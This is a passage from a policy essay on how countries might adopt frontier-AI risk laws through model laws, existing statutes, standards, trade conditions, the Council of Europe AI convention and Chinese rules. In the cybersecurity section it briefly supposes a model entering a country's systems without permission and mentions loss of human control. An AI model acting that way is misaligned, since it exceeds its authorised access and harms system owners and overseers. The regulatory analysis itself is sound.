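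Australia is the obvious candidate to write a law that other common-law countries could copy. Its government has already promised one, and drafters in Malaysia, Kenya or New Zealand could use the text almost unchanged. In the Spanish-speaking world, Chile might produce an adapted version of the EU Act for others to copy, which Spain does not have. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) compares Chile's AI bill with the EU Act, though it notes differences on copyright and human rights. If Chile's Congress added a frontier-risk provision, drafters elsewhere in Latin America would have a Spanish text that a country in their region had already adapted.

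French-speaking Africa has no such candidate, since France's rules on frontier models are the EU's.

South Korea's frontier-risk provision, in force since January 2026, has not spread to its neighbors Japan and Taiwan, whose codes also descend from German law. Both passed general AI laws without such a provision after South Korea had passed its own law, so their drafters could have borrowed the idea. A year or two is not long, but there is no sign yet that adoption by one country in a legal family leads others to follow.

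A legal family also needs a member with a law worth copying. Antigua and Barbuda is an English-speaking common-law country, but according to the Tony Blair Institute, its government was examining the EU AI Act with a view to similar rules. It had no Commonwealth AI statute to use as a model. An Australian act might have provided one, but copying it would also have meant copying any mistakes. Singapore once copied a wrong cross-reference from Australian securities law, and a badly drafted threshold could spread just as easily.

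### Model laws

A model law is a text that an international body drafts for legislatures to adapt, so countries don't have to start from a statute that another parliament wrote for its own purposes. In 1985, the UN's trade-law commission issued a model law on commercial arbitration in the UN's six official languages. More than 80 countries, including both common-law and civil-law ones, have since based legislation on it.

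The Commonwealth Secretariat's model statutes reach a limited group of countries, but those countries share drafting habits as well as English. Its 2002 model law on computer crime drew heavily on the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention. This gave common-law drafters European rules in a familiar form, much as British law brought EU competition rules to Hong Kong and Singapore. The Secretariat could write a similar model law based on the EU's duties for frontier developers.

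The Ibero-American data-protection standards set out what a good law should contain and leave the wording to each country. This suits a region where legislators tend to rewrite the laws they borrow, though the standards' effect on statutes is unclear.

A good model law on frontier risk would be short, leave the compute threshold to a regulation, and come in at least two versions that place the same duties on developers. A common-law version could let an attorney general go to court, as the American state laws do, and a civil-law version could let an agency issue orders and fines.

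The main weakness of a model law on frontier risk is low demand. Governments wanted the arbitration law because it made their countries more attractive places to do business, and a frontier-risk provision offers no such reward. A model law makes legislating easier for a government that has already decided to act, but it seldom persuades a government to act in the first place.

### Translations and training

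Machine translation has made official translations of a statute less important, but a shared glossary would still help. If three Arabic-speaking countries translated "systemic risk" three different ways, their lawyers could not easily use each other's guidance, and a developer could not file the same document in all three.

Training helps more, because drafters need to know why a clause is there before they can safely change it. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization that has worked with leaders in more than 45 countries, reports that governments in the Global South lack skilled staff and lose many of those they train to jobs abroad. A program that trains two drafters could easily lose both within three years. Training a whole office, or a regional body such as the Southern African Development Community, would be safer. An AI regulator could also revise other countries' drafts, as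 French-speaking data-protection regulators did for Madagascar.

The Institute warns against copying AI rules from one country to another because risks vary with culture and change over time. This is a sound objection to copying a list of high-risk uses, but it applies much less to catastrophic risk, since a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen can do so in Lima as well as in Lagos. Regulators' ability to judge the evidence does vary, and trainers should spend most of their time on that.

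### Clauses in existing laws

A government can avoid the long fight over a general AI law by adding a few paragraphs to a statute it already has. The regulator, courts and penalties are then already in place. The African Union's AI strategy urges members to amend existing laws, such as those on data protection and intellectual property.

Nigeria has shown that existing law can reach a large foreign company. In July 2024 its competition and consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million for violating data-protection rules. In Kenya, courts allowed former Facebook moderators to bring a $1.6 billion case under labor laws that, like Nigeria's rules, were not written with AI in mind.

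India's IT ministry used a statute from 2000 to tell technology companies to seek government approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after industry protested. The requirement was in an advisory, which is much easier to withdraw than an act of parliament. It also affected ordinary Indian software companies. A clause that applied only above a compute threshold would bind hardly any Indian firms, so it should meet less local opposition.

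Cybersecurity law is probably the best place for an incident-reporting duty. Many such laws already require banks, hospitals and power companies to report attacks to an agency. A new clause could require a developer to tell the same agency within, say, 72 hours of learning that its model had entered a system in the country without permission. Such a clause would have covered the Medicare breach.

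Product-safety law is a worse fit. It works well for AI inside machines and medical devices, where Brookings found that the EU's proposal changed the details of existing checks but not their scope. However, many product-safety statutes cover only physical goods, and elevator inspectors have little expertise that applies to language models.

Legal family matters a little in getting frontier-risk provisions adopted. Singapore and Malaysia modeled their computer-crime laws on Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, so one clause might fit several Commonwealth statutes with few changes. Elsewhere, each country would need its own wording, and developers would find the resulting rules harder to follow.

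### Technical standards

A statute can also require developers to follow a standard that engineers maintain, so that legislators need not describe the tests themselves. When methods improve, the standards body can revise the standard without another vote in parliament. Some countries' constitutions make this difficult because they let legislators refer only to a particular edition, so those countries' laws would still go out of date.

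The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A small country that based its frontier-risk provisions on such a standard could defend them more easily against a complaint from the United States than one that had invented its own test.

Brookings notes that European standards bodies have worked closely with international ones for decades, and that foreign companies and governments use this connection to influence EU rules. The resulting standards would not be purely European or tied to any legal family. But mostly large companies and rich countries have the time and money to send people to the meetings. A country in the Global South could therefore require a standard that it did not help write and that developers largely wrote for themselves.

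The larger problem is that a suitable standard hardly exists yet. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes how an organization should manage its AI systems, but a company can meet it without testing whether a model could help build a weapon. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to what legislators would need, but it is European, and companies may decline to sign it. A country that tied its frontier-risk provision to an unfinished standard could go years with a law that required nothing, as the delay to the EU's high-risk rules suggests.

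### Conditions on market access

A jurisdiction with a large market can get foreign governments to legislate by offering something in return, as the EU did for competition law through its trade agreements. The EU could ask its trade partners for frontier-risk provisions in the same way, but it has less reason to, because Kenyan or Chilean rules would do little to protect Europeans from models made in California.

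Each country can also set conditions for developers that want to sell there. Research cited by Brookings found that the EU has the most influence when it can shut a product out of its market. Most other countries have far less power, since a developer might skip a small market that made unusual demands. A small country would run less risk of this if it accepted paperwork prepared for other countries. For example, a developer is unlikely to leave Ghana over a request for a copy of a document already on the developer's website.

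A ministry could also refuse to buy a model unless the developer has published a safety framework and agreed to report incidents. It can often do this through a contract, without new legislation. However, the terms would protect only that ministry's systems, and a government could drop them to save money.

These conditions might also provoke the United States, which has resisted new AI rules abroad. A government that depends on American cloud services has to consider that Washington can restrict access too, as it did with Mythos and Fable.

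### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By mid-June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the EU (Council of Europe, 2026). *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the same number in a copy from October 2026 and only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

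The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states, according to the newsletter Data Phoenix. At least four more signatories have to ratify, and three of those must be member states because the EU is not one.

Legal family and language do not explain which countries have signed the treaty. Britain, Canada, the United States, Japan, Uruguay and Switzerland have signed, but no African country has. Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica and Peru helped negotiate it but have not signed, and neither has South Korea.

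The Council of Europe's AI convention would do little about frontier risk by itself. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no compute threshold or deadline for incident reports. Parties can apply its principles to private companies directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures," as Ukraine has declared it will. The EU has declared that it will meet its obligations toward companies through the AI Act. A country could therefore ratify the convention without requiring anything specific of a frontier developer.

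The Council of Europe's AI convention may become more useful later. The Council's 1981 data protection convention began among European countries, and its parties now include Uruguay, Mexico, Senegal and Mauritius, which between them legislate in three languages. In 2001 the Council added a protocol requiring independent regulators. The Council could similarly add a protocol on frontier models to the AI convention, and only states that wanted the protocol would have to join it. But the AI convention has received only one ratification in two years, so a protocol is unlikely to bind many countries this decade.

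### Chinese law

Chinese law is becoming more influential abroad, mostly through Chinese loans, construction projects and equipment rather than a shared legal family or language. Few countries outside the region legislate in Chinese, and China took much of its own private law from Germany and Japan.

*From Legal Transplants to Policy Irritants* argues that research on legal transplants does little to explain the changes that Chinese economic expansion brings. Its title echoes the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who in 1998 proposed "legal irritant" as a better name for a foreign rule that sets off unpredictable changes in the country that receives it. The idea fits AI well. A government that runs its public services on Chinese models may rewrite its procurement or security rules to deal with them without copying any Chinese law, and a computer comparison of statutes would miss the connection.

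There is little evidence so far that countries copy Chinese AI rules. Published accounts of the seven general AI laws outside the EU do not name China as a model, even for Vietnam, which also has a socialist legal tradition. A country that did copy China's rules would get a system for checking models before release, which most countries lack. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and the filing of algorithms for public services that could sway opinion. But the checks focus on what a chatbot may say about politics and other sensitive subjects, so officials trained on them might never check whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

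China also matters because its companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Chinese officials have begun to discuss severe risks, and a voluntary safety framework from September 2025 covers the loss of human control over AI. If Beijing made such commitments binding, it could impose requirements on these developers before they published a model, while most other governments can act only afterward.
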